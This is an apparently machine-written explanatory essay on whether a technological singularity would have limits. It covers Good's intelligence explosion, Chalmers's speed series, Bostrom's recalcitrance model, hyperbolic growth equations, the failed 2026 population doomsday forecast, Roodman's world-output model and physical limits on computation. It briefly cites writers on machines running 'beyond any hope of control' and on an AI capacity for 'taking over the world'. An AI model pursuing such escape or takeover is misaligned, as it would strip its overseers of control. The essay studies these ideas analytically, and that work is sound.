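# Whether a technological singularity would have limits, and what that means for existential catastrophe

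## What "unbounded" means, and what counts as an existential catastrophe

A technological singularity is a hypothetical period in which technology changes at an accelerating rate because something more intelligent than people is inventing it. The usual proposed cause is an intelligence explosion, in which people build machines that are better than people at designing machines, those machines design better ones, and the cycle repeats. Philosophers, computer scientists and economists have argued about the idea since the mid-twentieth century. Some expect a singularity to end disease and poverty, others expect it to cause human extinction, and many expect it not to happen.

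The terms "unbounded" and "existential catastrophe" are less clear than they sound. Part of the dispute is about how far a technological singularity could go. Machines might keep improving forever, or they might be limited by physics, by the nature of intelligence, or by the slow parts of research and manufacturing. Whether and where they stop affects a set of related arguments about existential catastrophe, which roughly means human extinction or a permanent loss on a comparable scale.

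### Where the idea comes from

The statistician I. J. Good gave the argument its standard form. Good (1959), in *Speculations on perceptrons and other automata*, predicted an "explosion" once a machine became good enough to design a better machine. Good (1965), in *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine*, gave the reasoning. He defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that can far surpass all the intellectual activities of any person, however clever. Because designing machines is one of those activities, an ultraintelligent machine could design even better machines, and the resulting "intelligence explosion" would leave human intelligence far behind. He concluded that the first ultraintelligent machine would be the last invention people ever needed to make, provided it was docile enough to tell them how to keep it under control.

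This argument leaves open how much better each machine is than its designer and how long each design takes, and both matter a great deal for limits. Improvement can continue forever without being unbounded. A line of machines could improve at every generation and never exceed some fixed level, just as a runner who covers half the remaining distance with every stride keeps getting closer to the finishing line but never crosses it.

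In the 1950s, the mathematician John von Neumann spoke of accelerating progress as approaching "some essential singularity" in human history, according to Stanislaw Ulam's later paraphrase of their conversation. In *The Coming Technological Singularity* (1993), Vernor Vinge, a mathematician and science-fiction writer, thought that von Neumann still had ordinary progress in mind. Vinge saw superhuman intelligence as the essence of the singularity, which he described as the point "where our models must be discarded and a new reality rules". This is a claim about the failure of human prediction and doesn't require anything to become infinite, although Vinge did write of a runaway "beyond any hope of control". He said he would be surprised if the event came before 2005 or after 2030.

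In one of the essays that popularized the idea of a singularity, Vinge also described what the world would look like if he was wrong and machine performance had a low limit. People might prove unable to automate the increasingly complex work of designing hardware, and its performance would then level off. They would have some very powerful machines but no way to improve them further. Vinge thought this would probably look like a golden age, and that it would also be the end of progress.

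### An infinity of generations in four years

The cleanest case of literally unbounded growth comes from the philosopher David Chalmers. Chalmers (2010), in *The Singularity*, took an older argument about computing speed, which he credited to the AI researcher Ray Solomonoff and quoted in a compact version by Eliezer Yudkowsky, and joined it to Good's argument about intelligence. (Yudkowsky, as Chalmers noted, no longer endorsed the argument from hardware trends.)

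Suppose that machines which think at human speed need two years to design a successor that is twice as fast and 10% more intelligent. Suppose that the successor also needs two years of its own thinking time, two "subjective" years, to achieve the same again. Because it thinks twice as fast, it gets through them in one calendar year. Its successor needs six months, the next three months, and the calendar time adds up like this:

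$$2 + 1 + \tfrac{1}{2} + \tfrac{1}{4} + \tfrac{1}{8} + \dots = 4$$

The sum has infinitely many terms but a finite total, so every generation arrives before the end of the fourth year. After $n$ generations, $4(1 - 1/2^n)$ years have passed, speed has multiplied by $2^n$, and intelligence has multiplied by $1.1^n$. Speed and intelligence therefore both pass every finite level within the four years. After ten generations, the machines think about a thousand times faster than people and are 2.6 times as intelligent as the first ones, and a day and a half remains. After twenty, they think about a million times faster than people and are nearly seven times as intelligent as the first ones, and two minutes remain.

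The arithmetic fails as a forecast because physics limits how fast machines can think. To produce the fiftieth generation, machines would have to do two years of thinking in about a tenth of a microsecond, the time light takes to travel some 34 metres. Chalmers acknowledged that the series cannot continue indefinitely if relativity and quantum mechanics are correct, or even if energy is finite in a universe that obeys classical physics. But he argued that human brains are unlikely to be anywhere near the physical limits on information processing, so the same process could still carry speed and intelligence far beyond human levels before reaching those limits. He thought this would be similar enough to a mathematical singularity for the name to be tolerable.

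Chalmers distinguished three senses of "singularity". The loose sense covers any ever-faster technological change with unpredictable consequences. The very strict sense is a point at which speed and intelligence go to infinity. His own "core" sense is the intelligence explosion that Good described, whether or not either becomes infinite. That explosion needs only finitely many steps, and Chalmers observed that a hundred or so would suffice if each were large enough and if greater intelligence kept bringing a proportionate gain in the ability to design intelligent systems.

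### Four ways for growth to end, or not to

Changing one assumption at a time in Chalmers's series gives four cases, which differ in where growth finally leads.

| Case | Meaning | How the series would have to run |
|---|---|---|
| Finite-time singularity | A quantity reaches infinity by a definite date | Every doubling of speed takes two subjective years, without end; infinity arrives at year four |
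| Endless growth | The quantity is finite at every date but eventually passes any level one names | Each doubling takes twice as much thinking as the one before, so a doubling arrives every two calendar years, without end |
| High ceiling | A finite limit far above present human capability | The doublings stop after the twentieth, at a million times human speed |
| Low ceiling | A finite limit at or only modestly above present human capability | The doublings stop after the first, at twice human speed |

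Only a finite-time singularity and endless growth are unbounded in any sense. Endless growth is much the weaker condition, because it can be very slow. A quantity that gains the same small amount every century eventually exceeds any given level.

Chalmers's considered view amounts to a high ceiling, and others who defend the idea claim no more than that. Muehlhauser and Salamon (2012) describe an intelligence explosion as a chain of events leading to systems far more capable than biological humanity as a whole. Thorstad's *Against the singularity hypothesis* (2024) collects the targets that advocates have set. Richard Loosemore and Ben Goertzel's was a general intelligence two to three orders of magnitude (100 to 1,000 times) above the human level. Chalmers defined superintelligence as a system at least as far beyond the most intelligent human as that human is beyond a mouse. These claims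 are enormous, and Thorstad, who is a critic, thinks that nobody has supported them. But they are finite, so refuting the infinite version does not refute them.

Fewer writers in this literature have defended a low ceiling. Chalmers considered three reasons why humans might already be at a limit point. They might be about as intelligent as a system can be, there might be no easy path from minds like theirs to better ones, or their capacity to create intelligence might happen to stop at the human level. He found none of these very plausible in advance of evidence, but thought they were worth recording.

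The cases are defined by where growth ends, not by how quickly it gets there. A civilisation might take ten thousand years to reach a high ceiling, without an explosion or a singularity. Thorstad's objections are mostly about speed. He doubts that rapid growth would last, and says explicitly that his reasons do not make a singularity physically impossible. Fast growth by itself is also poor evidence about the height of the ceiling. In the version of the series that stops at the twentieth doubling, the world is indistinguishable from one headed for infinity until the last two minutes of the four years.

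The line between "high" and "low" is also vague. A machine that did everything ten times better than the best human expert might count as modestly superhuman for the purposes of physics but overwhelmingly so for the purposes of war.

### Unbounded in what?

A limit is always a limit on some quantity. In *Singularity Hypotheses*, a 2012 collection of essays for and against the idea, Eden, Moor and colleagues found that the many accounts of a singularity share two features, acceleration and discontinuity. In Thorstad's version of this scheme, a singularity hypothesis has three components: a quantity, the claim that it will undergo accelerating growth, and the claim that this growth will produce a discontinuity, or turning point, in human history.

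Neither acceleration nor discontinuity implies that the quantity is unbounded. Growth can accelerate for a while and then reach a limit, and that limit may lie well past the point at which history changes course. According to Eden and colleagues, writers seem to have borrowed the word "singularity" more from black holes than from mathematics. In a black hole, familiar quantities stop making sense and an event horizon hides what lies beyond it.

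Authors track very different quantities. Ray Kurzweil, the best-known populariser of the singularity, tracks computations per second per dollar. Alvin and Heidi Toffler, in the 1970s, tracked the total output of goods and services. The oldest quantity listed by Eden and colleagues comes from the American historian Henry Adams, who proposed in 1904 to measure technological progress by the coal that society burned, and whose formulae put the singularity at about 2025. Because the supply of coal is finite, its consumption could never have gone to infinity, whatever happened to technology. A limit on one quantity therefore need not be a limit on all of them.

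Five quantities recur in arguments about the far future: speed of thought, intelligence, technology, economic output, and the resources a civilisation controls.

Speed and intelligence are the easiest to separate. Chalmers treats them as independent, so either could explode without the other. Vinge called a human-equivalent mind running on fast hardware "weak superhumanity" and suspected that "strong superhumanity" was profoundly different. He doubted that a dog's mind run at very high speed would reach any human insight, even after a thousand years of doggy living. If he was right, even a very high limit on speed would do little to raise a low limit on intelligence. A limit on speed would still allow the number of minds to grow. Solomonoff had already discussed a growing population of artificial researchers, in which new members need not be faster than earlier ones.

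Intelligence also has no natural unit. Computing speed and energy do, so claims about their limits have a definite meaning. Chalmers pointed out that if his argument for an intelligence explosion succeeds on one scale of intelligence, it will almost certainly fail on another, perhaps a logarithmic one. Whether intelligence has a limit also depends on the scale. If a positive measure $x$ grows without limit, $x/(1+x)$ ranks all systems in the same order but never exceeds 1. The question of whether intelligence is "bounded" therefore has no answer until somebody ties the scale to something that matters independently, such as the problems a system can solve or the contests it can win. Chalmers proposed admitting only measures that fit ordinary intuitions about intelligence, which is sensible, though intuitions are a weak guide to minds far above the human level.

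Chalmers also showed how to make the argument without the word "intelligence". It requires a capacity that amplifies itself, such as programming ability, and another capacity that people care about and that rises with the first. His examples of the second include doing science, creating weapons, taking over the world, bringing about world peace and being happy. An explosion in programming ability would increase each of these only to the extent that the two are correlated, and Chalmers thought the correlation more plausible for science than for happiness. So the ability to destroy and the ability to live well might level off at different levels.

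Technology, output and resources can also stop growing at different times. A civilisation that has invented everything worth inventing could still settle more star systems, increasing the matter and energy under its control. A civilisation with a fixed stock of matter and energy could keep finding better uses for them. Output could rise in either case, though how long it could do so depends partly on what counts as output.

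### What counts as an existential catastrophe

In 1959 Good wrote that an intelligence explosion might lead to "a Utopia or to the extermination of the human race". His 1965 paper opens with the claim that human survival depends on building an ultraintelligent machine early. Vinge named physical extinction as one possible outcome but added that it might not be the scariest, since humans might instead survive the way animals survive among humans.

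Vinge's remark shows why the usual definitions cover more than extinction. The philosopher Nick Bostrom, in his 2013 paper *Existential Risk Prevention as Global Priority*, counted both the premature extinction of intelligent life from Earth and the permanent, drastic loss of its potential to develop in a good direction. Ord (2020), in *The precipice*, defines an existential catastrophe as the destruction of humanity's long-term potential. He sorts these catastrophes by the outcome they make permanent: a world without humans, a world in which civilisation has collapsed and cannot recover, or a dystopia in which civilisation is intact but in a terrible form of little or no value. In a passage that opens Convergence Analysis' *Are existential risks just about humanity*, Ord explains that by "humanity" he does not mean to exclude other animals, the environment or the successors of *Homo sapiens*.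 A future in which people gradually gave way to worthy descendants of some other kind need not be a catastrophe.

Under these definitions, an existential catastrophe has to be both severe, in how much is lost, and irreversible, in that no one can ever get it back. A plague that killed half the world's population would be about as severe as anything in history, but it would not be existential if the survivors rebuilt within a few centuries. The death of a language with no written record is irreversible, but the loss is small measured against the whole human future. *Existential catastrophe*, a wiki entry on the EA Forum, the effective altruism movement's main discussion site, applies this test to the collapse of civilisation. It counts a collapse as existential only if it is global and irreversible, and classes a global collapse that people can reverse as just a global catastrophe.

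Greaves, in *Concepts of existential catastrophe*, asks whether a definition should depend on how things actually turn out or on the prospects at the time, and, if on prospects, whether it should require a loss of potential or of expected value (the average value of the possible futures, weighted by their probabilities). Suppose a government takes power that will probably, but not certainly, rule badly forever. Excellent futures are still possible, so in one sense the potential remains, but they are now very unlikely, so most of the expected value is lost. These choices make no difference for extinction, which eliminates both potential and expected value, but they matter for dystopias and for technologies that have been released but have not yet done their damage.

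Ceilings affect both how much a catastrophe destroys and whether the loss is permanent. The amount destroyed depends on what would have happened without the catastrophe, and a future with a low ceiling contains less to lose than one in which growth never ends. Permanence depends on what later people or machines could do about the loss, and therefore on whether they can still invent something that their predecessors or rulers did not have.

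As far as anyone can tell, where are the limits on speed, intelligence, technology, output and resources? And which arguments about existential catastrophe depend on where those limits are, or on whether they exist at all?

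## How growth equations produce infinity, and how a limit changes them

Chalmers's series reaches infinity because each doubling takes half as long as the one before it. Models of an intelligence explosion, of world population and of the world economy produce infinity in the same way, and many of them are versions of one equation. If $I$ is the quantity that grows, then

$$\frac{dI}{dt} = k\,I^{1+a}$$

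The left-hand side is the speed at which $I$ rises, $k$ is a positive constant that sets the pace, and the exponent $a$ describes the feedback. Dividing both sides by $I$ gives the growth rate, or proportional gain per year, which is $kI^a$. As $I$ gets larger, the growth rate rises if $a$ is positive, stays the same if $a$ is zero, and falls if $a$ is negative.

### The sign of the exponent

Suppose $I$ starts at $I_0$. When $a = 0$ the solution is ordinary exponential growth, $I = I_0e^{kt}$, which is slower than its reputation. Thorstad points out that a quantity growing at 2% a year needs almost 350 years to become a thousand times larger, and that one which doubles every two years still needs twenty. For any other value of $a$ the solution is

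$$I(t) = \left(I_0^{-a} - a\,k\,t\right)^{-1/a}$$

If $a$ is positive, the bracket shrinks steadily and hits zero on a definite date. The power outside the bracket is negative, so $I$ goes to infinity on that date, which is

$$T = \frac{1}{a\,k\,I_0^{a}} = \frac{1}{a\,g_0}$$

Here $g_0$ is the initial growth rate. Any positive $a$ produces infinity in a finite time, but a smaller $a$ takes longer. Starting from 10% annual growth, reaching infinity takes 10 years when $a = 1$, 20 years when $a = 0.5$, and 1,000 years when $a = 0.01$. This is called hyperbolic growth.

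If $a$ is negative, the bracket grows and $I$ rises forever, but its percentage growth rate falls. At $a = -1$, for example, $I$ rises in a straight line. No value of $a$ produces a ceiling, so a model that levels off needs something beyond diminishing returns of this kind.

The table starts every case at $I = 1$ with growth of 10% a year.

| Exponent $a$ | After 5 years | After 19 years | After 100 years |
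|---|---|---|---|
| −1 | 1.5 | 2.9 | 11 |
| −0.5 | 1.6 | 3.8 | 36 |
| 0 | 1.6 | 6.7 | 22,000 |
| 0.5 | 1.8 | 400 | infinite since year 20 |
| 1 | 2.0 | infinite since year 10 | infinite since year 10 |

After five years, the case that becomes infinite at year ten is only a third larger than the case that grows linearly. Anyone with slightly noisy data would struggle to tell the two apart.

In Chalmers's series for speed, $a = 1$ and $k$ is a quarter per year. In general, each doubling takes $2^{-a}$ times as long as the one before, so when $a = 1$ each takes half as long.

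Chalmers's warning about logarithmic scales applies to exponential growth, whose logarithm is a straight line, but not to a finite-time singularity. If $I$ becomes infinite on some date, its logarithm becomes infinite on the same date.

### Bostrom's version: effort divided by difficulty

The best-known model of this kind for machine intelligence comes from Bostrom's book *Superintelligence* (2014). In it, the rate at which a system's intelligence rises equals "optimization power" divided by "recalcitrance". Optimization power is the amount of design effort going into the system, weighted by the quality of that effort. Recalcitrance is the effort needed for one more unit of intelligence.

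His worked example makes an assumption about each. The effort has two parts: a constant amount from people outside, and the system's own contribution, which is proportional to its intelligence. Units can be chosen so that the outside effort is 1 and the system contributes just as much when $I = 1$. Recalcitrance is then assumed to fall as intelligence rises, in proportion to $1/I$. Dividing by $1/I$ is the same as multiplying by $I$, so

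$$\frac{dI}{dt} = k\,I\,(1 + I)$$

To set $k$, Bostrom supposes that outside effort alone would double the system's capacity every 18 months. That makes $k$ equal to $\ln 2/18$ per month. Starting from $I = 1$, the solution is

$$I(t) = \frac{e^{kt}}{2 - e^{kt}}$$

Intelligence doubles after 7.5 months. It reaches ten times its starting level after 15.5 months and a hundred times after 17.7. It passes a thousand times its starting level about 19 hours before the end of month 18, when the denominator reaches zero and intelligence becomes infinite. Outside effort alone would have doubled intelligence once by then.

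This example starts when the system already does half the work. If it instead starts when the system contributes only a hundredth as much as people do, the equation takes about ten years to reach infinity, and for most of that time growth looks like an ordinary exponential. AI systems already contribute something, and Forethought's *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* lists early cases in which AI has found better training algorithms and helped write the code of new AI systems.

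The infinity comes almost entirely from the assumption about recalcitrance. With everything else the same, including the initial speed, intelligence after 18 months is 3 instead of infinity if recalcitrance is constant, and about 2.1 if recalcitrance rises in proportion to $I$.

Bostrom appeals to the history of computing as a reason to expect recalcitrance to fall. If computers doubled in capacity every 18 months while roughly constant effort went into improving them, then the effort needed for each additional unit of capacity must have fallen as capacity rose. Thorstad replies that capacity isn't the same as intelligence, and that the effort wasn't constant. The number of transistors in the best circuits rose about 33-million-fold between 1972 and 2022, but few people would say that computers became 33 million times more intelligent. And by an estimate he cites, the research needed to keep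 hardware doubling rose eighteenfold between 1971 and 2014.

These two objections don't carry equal weight. At one doubling every two years, transistor counts rose about three-million-fold between 1971 and 2014, while effort rose only eighteenfold, so the effort needed per additional transistor fell enormously. If transistors were a fair measure of intelligence, that effort fell roughly as $I^{-0.8}$, where Bostrom assumed $I^{-1}$. With this exponent, his model still reaches infinity, but later. Thorstad's conclusion that recalcitrance was rising is correct if one counts effort per doubling, but Bostrom's equation doesn't define recalcitrance that way.

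The serious objection is the one about intelligence. Thorstad cites evidence that exponential increases in computing power have brought roughly linear improvements in chess ratings and weather prediction. If intelligence behaves the same way, each doubling of capacity added the same amount of intelligence but took more effort than the last. In that case recalcitrance, as Bostrom defines it, rose eighteenfold, and the equation no longer produces infinity. The history of hardware can't settle the question without an account of how intelligence depends on hardware.

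Bostrom has other reasons for expecting low recalcitrance. For example, a new system could take over spare hardware and read large stores of text. A commenter on *Superintelligence 6*, an online reading guide to the chapter, objected that such gains happen only once. A single jump raises $I$ without changing $a$, so it can make an infinity arrive sooner but can't create one.

### Adding a ceiling

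The usual way to put a limit into a growth equation goes back to the nineteenth-century mathematician Pierre-François Verhulst. Call the ceiling $K$ and multiply the growth by the fraction of it that remains unused:

$$\frac{dI}{dt} = k\,I^{1+a}\left(1 - \frac{I}{K}\right)$$

When $I$ is a thousandth of $K$, the extra factor lowers the growth rate by 0.1%. At a hundredth of $K$ it lowers it by 1%, at a tenth by 10%, and at half by 50%. Growth stops at $K$. (What physics implies about the size of $K$ is a separate matter.)

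The next table compares curves with and without the ceiling at the same moment, for a ceiling a million times the starting level.

| When the unlimited curve reaches | Exponential growth with the ceiling ($a = 0$) is lower by | Hyperbolic growth with the ceiling ($a = 1$) is lower by |
|---|---|---|
| $K/1000$ | 0.1% | 0.7% |
| $K/100$ | 1% | 8% |
| $K/10$ | 9% | 52% |
| $K$ | 50% | 92% |

For exponential growth, the curves with and without a ceiling $K$ are hard to tell apart until they reach a tenth of $K$. For hyperbolic growth, they separate earlier, at about a hundredth of $K$. But the gap in height overstates the difference, because both curves are nearly vertical by then and a trivial delay produces a large gap. On Chalmers's timetable, the limited curve reaches a tenth of $K$ only 24 minutes after the unlimited one. When the unlimited curve becomes infinite, the limited curve is still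 below a tenth of $K$.

At best, a record of past acceleration gives a minimum height for the ceiling. If growth rates can be measured to within 10% and show no sign of slowing, the ceiling is at least ten times the present level. The same measurements would be equally consistent with a ceiling ten thousand times the present level, or with no ceiling.

Even that inference assumes that the analyst knows $k$ and $a$, and that the brake has Verhulst's particular shape, which isn't guaranteed. If the braking factor were $1 - (I/K)^{10}$, the brake would slow growth by only 0.1% halfway to the ceiling, and almost all the braking would come near the end. If it were $1 - (I/K)^{0.1}$, the brake would already halve the growth rate at a thousandth of $K$. The factor of ten therefore depends on using Verhulst's formula.

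### Infinite population by Friday 13 November 2026

World population is a real case to test this on. In November 1960 Heinz von Foerster, Patricia Mora and Lawrence Amiot, of the University of Illinois, predicted in *Science* that it would approach infinity on Friday 13 November 2026.

They had a theory as well as a curve. In most species, crowding means competition, so growth slows as numbers rise. People can talk to each other, and von Foerster and his colleagues argued that this lets them act as a coalition against nature, so that a larger population might grow faster. They collected 24 estimates of world population from the time of Christ to 1958 and fitted

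$$N = \frac{1.79 \times 10^{11}}{\tau^{0.99}}$$

where $\tau$ is the number of years left until the infinity. In the notation used above, $a$ is about 1.01, almost exactly Chalmers's value. The fit was good, with a typical error of about 7%, and it gave the date a margin of five and a half years either way. They claimed that Napoleon, with the population figures available to him, could have predicted the date to within 30 years. Extended backwards the formula does worse. It puts the first human being about 200 billion years ago, long before the universe existed.

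For several decades the forecast seemed more reliable than it was. In 1987 Stuart Umpleby published a follow-up in *Science* titled "World Population: Still Ahead of Schedule". Willms, in *Doomsday, Friday November 13, 2026; Is it Really Coming?*, noted that population was still ahead of the curve in 1994, halfway between the forecast and doomsday. The web page *End of the world in 2026?* dates population's fall below the curve to around 2000. The formula gives about 6.9 billion people for that year, but the true number was just over 6.1 billion.

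As of early October 2026, the date is five weeks away. The formula gives a population of about 480 billion for the middle of this year, whereas the United Nations' figure is about 8.3 billion.

The growth rate showed that the formula was failing about 25 years before total population did. Roodman's *Modeling the Human Trajectory* (2020) reports that the rate peaked at 2.1% a year in 1968 and has since fallen by half. The formula predicted only 1.7% in 1968, but 3.7% by 2000. Because population had been growing faster than predicted before the slowdown, the total stayed close to the curve long after the formula's mechanism had stopped working.

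The growth rate depended on how many children people chose to have, and the equation had no way to represent a change in that. *End of the world in 2026?* attributes the equation's failure to its lack of any limit on resources. The equation does lack one, and no planet could hold an infinite population, but scarcity doesn't seem to be why growth slowed. Roodman observes that women in most of the world are having fewer children while material standards of living are higher, which is not what we would expect if food were running out.

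Resources may have limited population at some higher level, but growth slowed before population reached it. Thorstad, who uses the same example, cites 2019 United Nations projections that population will level off at around 11 billion by 2100.

The date was also less certain than the stated margin of error suggests. *End of the world in 2026?* lets readers adjust the curve, and reports that a curve with a slightly different exponent that reaches infinity around 2100 also fits reasonably well.

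### Two kinds of growth explosion

Economists distinguish growth that reaches infinity from growth that keeps accelerating. In *Artificial Intelligence and Economic Growth*, Aghion, Jones and Jones call the accelerating kind a Type I explosion, in which growth rates rise without bound but are finite on every date. In a Type II explosion, output becomes infinite in finite time, which is a finite-time singularity. Ordinary exponential growth is neither, since its growth rate never changes. Trammell and Korinek adopt both terms in *Economic growth under transformative AI* and add two milder possibilities, a one-time permanent rise in the growth rate and a fall in it.

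The economist Robert Solow joked that a quantity that eventually exceeds any bound is very different from one that will "exceed any stated bound before Christmas".

No value of $a$ in the basic equation gives a Type I explosion. At zero the growth rate is constant, and at anything above zero there is an infinity. A Type I explosion needs feedback weaker than any positive power of $I$. Aghion and colleagues get it by supposing that machines take over all the tasks in producing goods, while ideas keep improving at a steady rate $g$ from some other source. Output is then proportional to the stock of machines, and its growth rate is

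$$g_Y = g + sA$$

where $A$ is the level of technology and $s$ is the share of output that people invest (leaving out wear and tear). If technology improves by 2% a year and $sA$ starts at 3%, the economy grows by 5% a year at first, by about 24% a year after a century, and by more than 160% a year after two. No date ever arrives at which output is infinite.

Automating research is more powerful, because ideas then help to produce ideas. Aghion and colleagues reduce this case to $dA/dt = A^{1+\varphi}$, which is the basic equation with $\varphi$ in place of $a$. Technology becomes infinite at time $1/(\varphi A_0^{\varphi})$ if $\varphi$ is positive, and there is no explosion if it is zero or negative. They add that much of the evidence on research suggests new ideas are getting harder to find, which points towards low values of $\varphi$. They also show that output can stay finite even if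 machine intelligence becomes infinite, provided that output requires physical tasks and productivity at those tasks has a fixed maximum.

Aghion and colleagues read Vinge as predicting a Type II explosion and Kurzweil as predicting a Type I explosion. This seems slightly unfair to Vinge, whose definition doesn't require an infinity.

### Twelve thousand years of world output

David Roodman, then at the grant-making foundation Open Philanthropy, made the most careful attempt to fit a growth equation to economic history. *On the probability distribution of long-term changes in the growth rate* (Roodman 2020) uses estimates of gross world product (the value of everything the world produces in a year) from 10,000 BCE to 2019. Over that time it rose from about $1.6 billion to $73.6 trillion in 1990 dollars. The early figures are rough; the one for 10,000 BCE is four million people multiplied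 by a subsistence income of $400.

Roodman's equation adds random shocks to the basic one, so plagues and lucky inventions can move output off its expected path. He hoped this would make infinity possible without making it inevitable. His best estimate of $a$, which he calls $B$, is 0.55 (standard error 0.05), so each doubling of output tends to take about two-thirds as long as the last.

In simulations that start in 10,000 BCE, the date when output becomes infinite varies widely. In one it happens by 3000 BCE, and in others it still hasn't happened by 5000 CE. When simulations start from actual output in 2019, the median date is 2047, give or take 16 years, and the chance that output never becomes infinite is about 1 in $10^{69}$.

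Roodman rightly doesn't take that last number at face value. It measures uncertainty within the model but leaves out the chance that the model is wrong, and there are signs that it is. Output in 1820, 1870 and 1913 was surprisingly high given what came before, and output since 1990 has been surprisingly low. If the model were right, its errors would be scattered instead of coming in runs. An infinity in 2047 with $B$ at 0.55 also implies growth of about 6.6% a year in 2019, but the world economy took 19 years to double up to that date, which is about 3.7% a year. Population also fell behind its curve, and that shortfall turned out to be permanent. Roodman thinks the economic slowdown might be a pause lasting a century or so, and the data don't rule that out.

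The exercise does show how easily standard economics can produce an infinity. Roodman's example starts with one unit each of labour, capital, skills and technology, and an output of 1. Over a generation, people invest enough to double labour, capital and skills, which doubles output. They also double technology, and because everybody can use an idea at once, output doubles again, to 4. With four times as much to invest, each input rises from 2 to 6 in the next generation. Tripling labour, capital and skills triples output, and tripling technology triples it again, to 36. Another round takes it to 1,764. The successive increases are fourfold, ninefold and forty-nine-fold.

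Textbook growth models avoid producing infinity by assuming that technology improves at a fixed rate set outside the model. Roodman argues that such models produce steady growth only because economists build it in. Once investment can affect every input, including technology, the system almost always explodes or decays. It can explode even if ideas are getting harder to find, as long as investment in finding them grows fast enough.

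He then added a natural resource that sunlight slowly replenishes and economic activity uses up. In the simulation, the growing stock of resources makes the take-off happen about a thousand years earlier. The booming economy then consumes resources much faster than they recover, so the stock plunges and output falls too.

This is very different from Verhulst's ceiling, where growth slows smoothly and $I$ settles at $K$. Verhulst's factor limits the current level, so it slows growth more as the level rises. A stock of resources limits total use over time, so the economy can grow past any level it could sustain before shortages slow it, and then it has to shrink. Finite resources can therefore lead to either a plateau or a collapse. Roodman's collapse depends on a fixed rate of damage per unit of output, though, and he points out that real people would respond, for instance by switching to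 cleaner energy.

### What an infinity in a model shows

Nobody in this literature expects infinite output or an infinite number of people. Since the real quantity stays finite, an equation that makes it infinite on some date must stop being true before that date. We can conclude this without knowing where the limits are.

It is even possible to say by when. If the quantity can never exceed some maximum $M$, the equation must fail before its curve reaches $M$, which happens at

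$$T - \frac{1}{a\,k\,M^{a}}$$

The simple curve with Roodman's exponent reaches infinity in 2047. If world output can never exceed ten times its 2019 level, the equation must fail by about 2039. If the limit is a million times the 2019 level, it must fail about five days before the infinity. Raising the limit by a factor of a hundred thousand therefore delays the failure by less than eight years.

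It is harder to know which assumption will fail. Some are only mathematical conveniences. Calculus treats innovation as infinitely many infinitely small steps that spread around the world instantly, but Roodman notes that real inventions take time to adopt. When his example with four inputs is calculated one generation at a time, it produces enormous numbers but never reaches infinity. If this kind of assumption fails, growth could still go far beyond anything in history, and he thinks AI is the most plausible route to such growth. If resources run out instead, the growth that the same equation describes could precede a collapse. The feedback might also weaken, so that $a$ drops to zero or below and growth continues at an ordinary pace.

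A growth equation can also fail long before the date at which it reaches infinity. Population growth began to slow 58 years before von Foerster's date and only eight years after he published it, when there were fewer than four billion people.

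## What physics allows: computation, energy and space

Verhulst's equation needs a value for the ceiling $K$, and past growth can give at best a minimum. Physics can give a maximum for anything measured in physical units. Intelligence has no such unit, but it requires computation, which requires energy, which has to be collected from some region of space. All three have physical limits.

### The price of erasing a bit

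Computers turn almost all their electricity into heat. In 1961 Rolf Landauer, a physicist at IBM, showed that part of this heat is unavoidable. Lloyd (2000), in *Ultimate physical limits to computation*, gives the reasoning. The basic laws of physics never turn two different states into the same state, so information can't simply vanish. When a computer resets a bit (a 0 or a 1) to 0, the record of what the bit held has to go somewhere. If it doesn't go into another part of the memory, it goes into the random motion of molecules, which is heat. The least possible amount is $k_BT\ln 2$, where $k_B$ is Boltzmann's constant and $T$ is the temperature above absolute zero. At room temperature, about 300 kelvin, this comes to

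$$1.38\times10^{-23}\times 300\times 0.693 \approx 2.9\times10^{-21}\ \text{joules}$$

One joule can therefore power at most about $3.5\times10^{20}$ erasures. Cooling the computer doesn't help. A chip at 150 kelvin needs half as much energy per erasure, but even a perfect refrigerator uses as much energy as the chip saves. Running the chip colder saves energy overall only if the surroundings are cold too, which matters for the very distant future.

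Landauer's limit applies to erasing information, not to computing in general. In the 1950s von Neumann wrongly guessed that every logical operation must use this much energy. The operation NOT turns 0 into 1 and 1 into 0, so it can be reversed and need not produce any heat. AND takes two bits and returns one. If the answer is 0, the inputs could have been any of three pairs, and losing the information about which pair it was produces heat. But a reversible gate with three inputs and three outputs can compute AND by keeping the original inputs next to the answer. In 1973 Charles Bennett showed that reversible steps are enough for any computation. A reversible computer could in principle use far less energy per operation than Landauer's limit, although it would still need energy to erase its errors.

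Lloyd derived a separate limit on speed, which depends on how much energy a computer contains and not on how much it uses up. In quantum mechanics, a system with average energy $E$ needs at least $\pi\hbar/2E$ seconds to change from one distinguishable state to another, where $\hbar$ is Planck's reduced constant. It can therefore perform at most $2E/\pi\hbar$ operations a second. One kilogram of matter contains $mc^2$, or $9\times10^{16}$ joules, so its maximum is

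$$\frac{2\times 8.99\times10^{16}}{3.14\times 1.055\times10^{-34}} \approx 5.4\times10^{50}\ \text{operations per second}$$

Dividing the energy among more processors makes each of them slower in proportion, so the total stays the same.

Forethought's *How Far Can AI Progress Before Hitting Effective Physical Limits?* (2025) puts current chips at about $10^{13}$ arithmetic operations per joule. A one-kilogram machine using such chips and drawing a kilowatt would perform $10^{16}$ operations a second, more than 34 orders of magnitude below Lloyd's maximum. If its speed doubled every two years, reaching that maximum would take about 230 years.

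Lloyd doesn't claim that anyone will build a computer that reaches the limit. Such a computer could leave none of its energy locked up in the mass of its particles, so it could not be made of anything like ordinary matter. In 2000 he calculated that two more decades of progress at the usual rate would produce computers that handled information on the scale of single atoms. More than two decades later, ordinary chips still use a great many atoms for each bit, although no law of physics prevented them from reaching that scale.

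### Thirty-two orders of magnitude

Forethought, a research group that studies the consequences of advanced AI, used Landauer's limit when estimating how far AI could progress. It measured progress in effective compute and considered three ways to increase it: better software, better chips, and more chips with the energy to run them. The gains from these three sources multiply, so their orders of magnitude add.

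For its software estimate, Forethought assumes that a person's lifetime learning takes about $10^{24}$ arithmetic operations. It guessed that training GPT-6 would take $10^{29}$, by supposing that the jump from GPT-4 to GPT-6 would be as big as the jump from GPT-2 to GPT-4. The note came out in March 2025, before OpenAI announced GPT-6 Astra in September 2026, so the figure isn't a measurement of that model. If GPT-6, once trained, got as much out of each computation as a brain does, it would have needed 100,000 times as much training as a person. In that case, software could improve by at least five orders of magnitude, since brains already learn that efficiently.

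Brains are probably not the best possible learners either. People spend little of their lives in focused study, and they can pool what they know only by talking or writing. Evolution found the brain's methods by blind search, under biological constraints. Davidson and Houlden, whose estimate Forethought borrows, think these inefficiencies leave room for another 4 to 10 orders of magnitude of improvement. The total is then 9 to 15, and Forethought uses the midpoint, 12.

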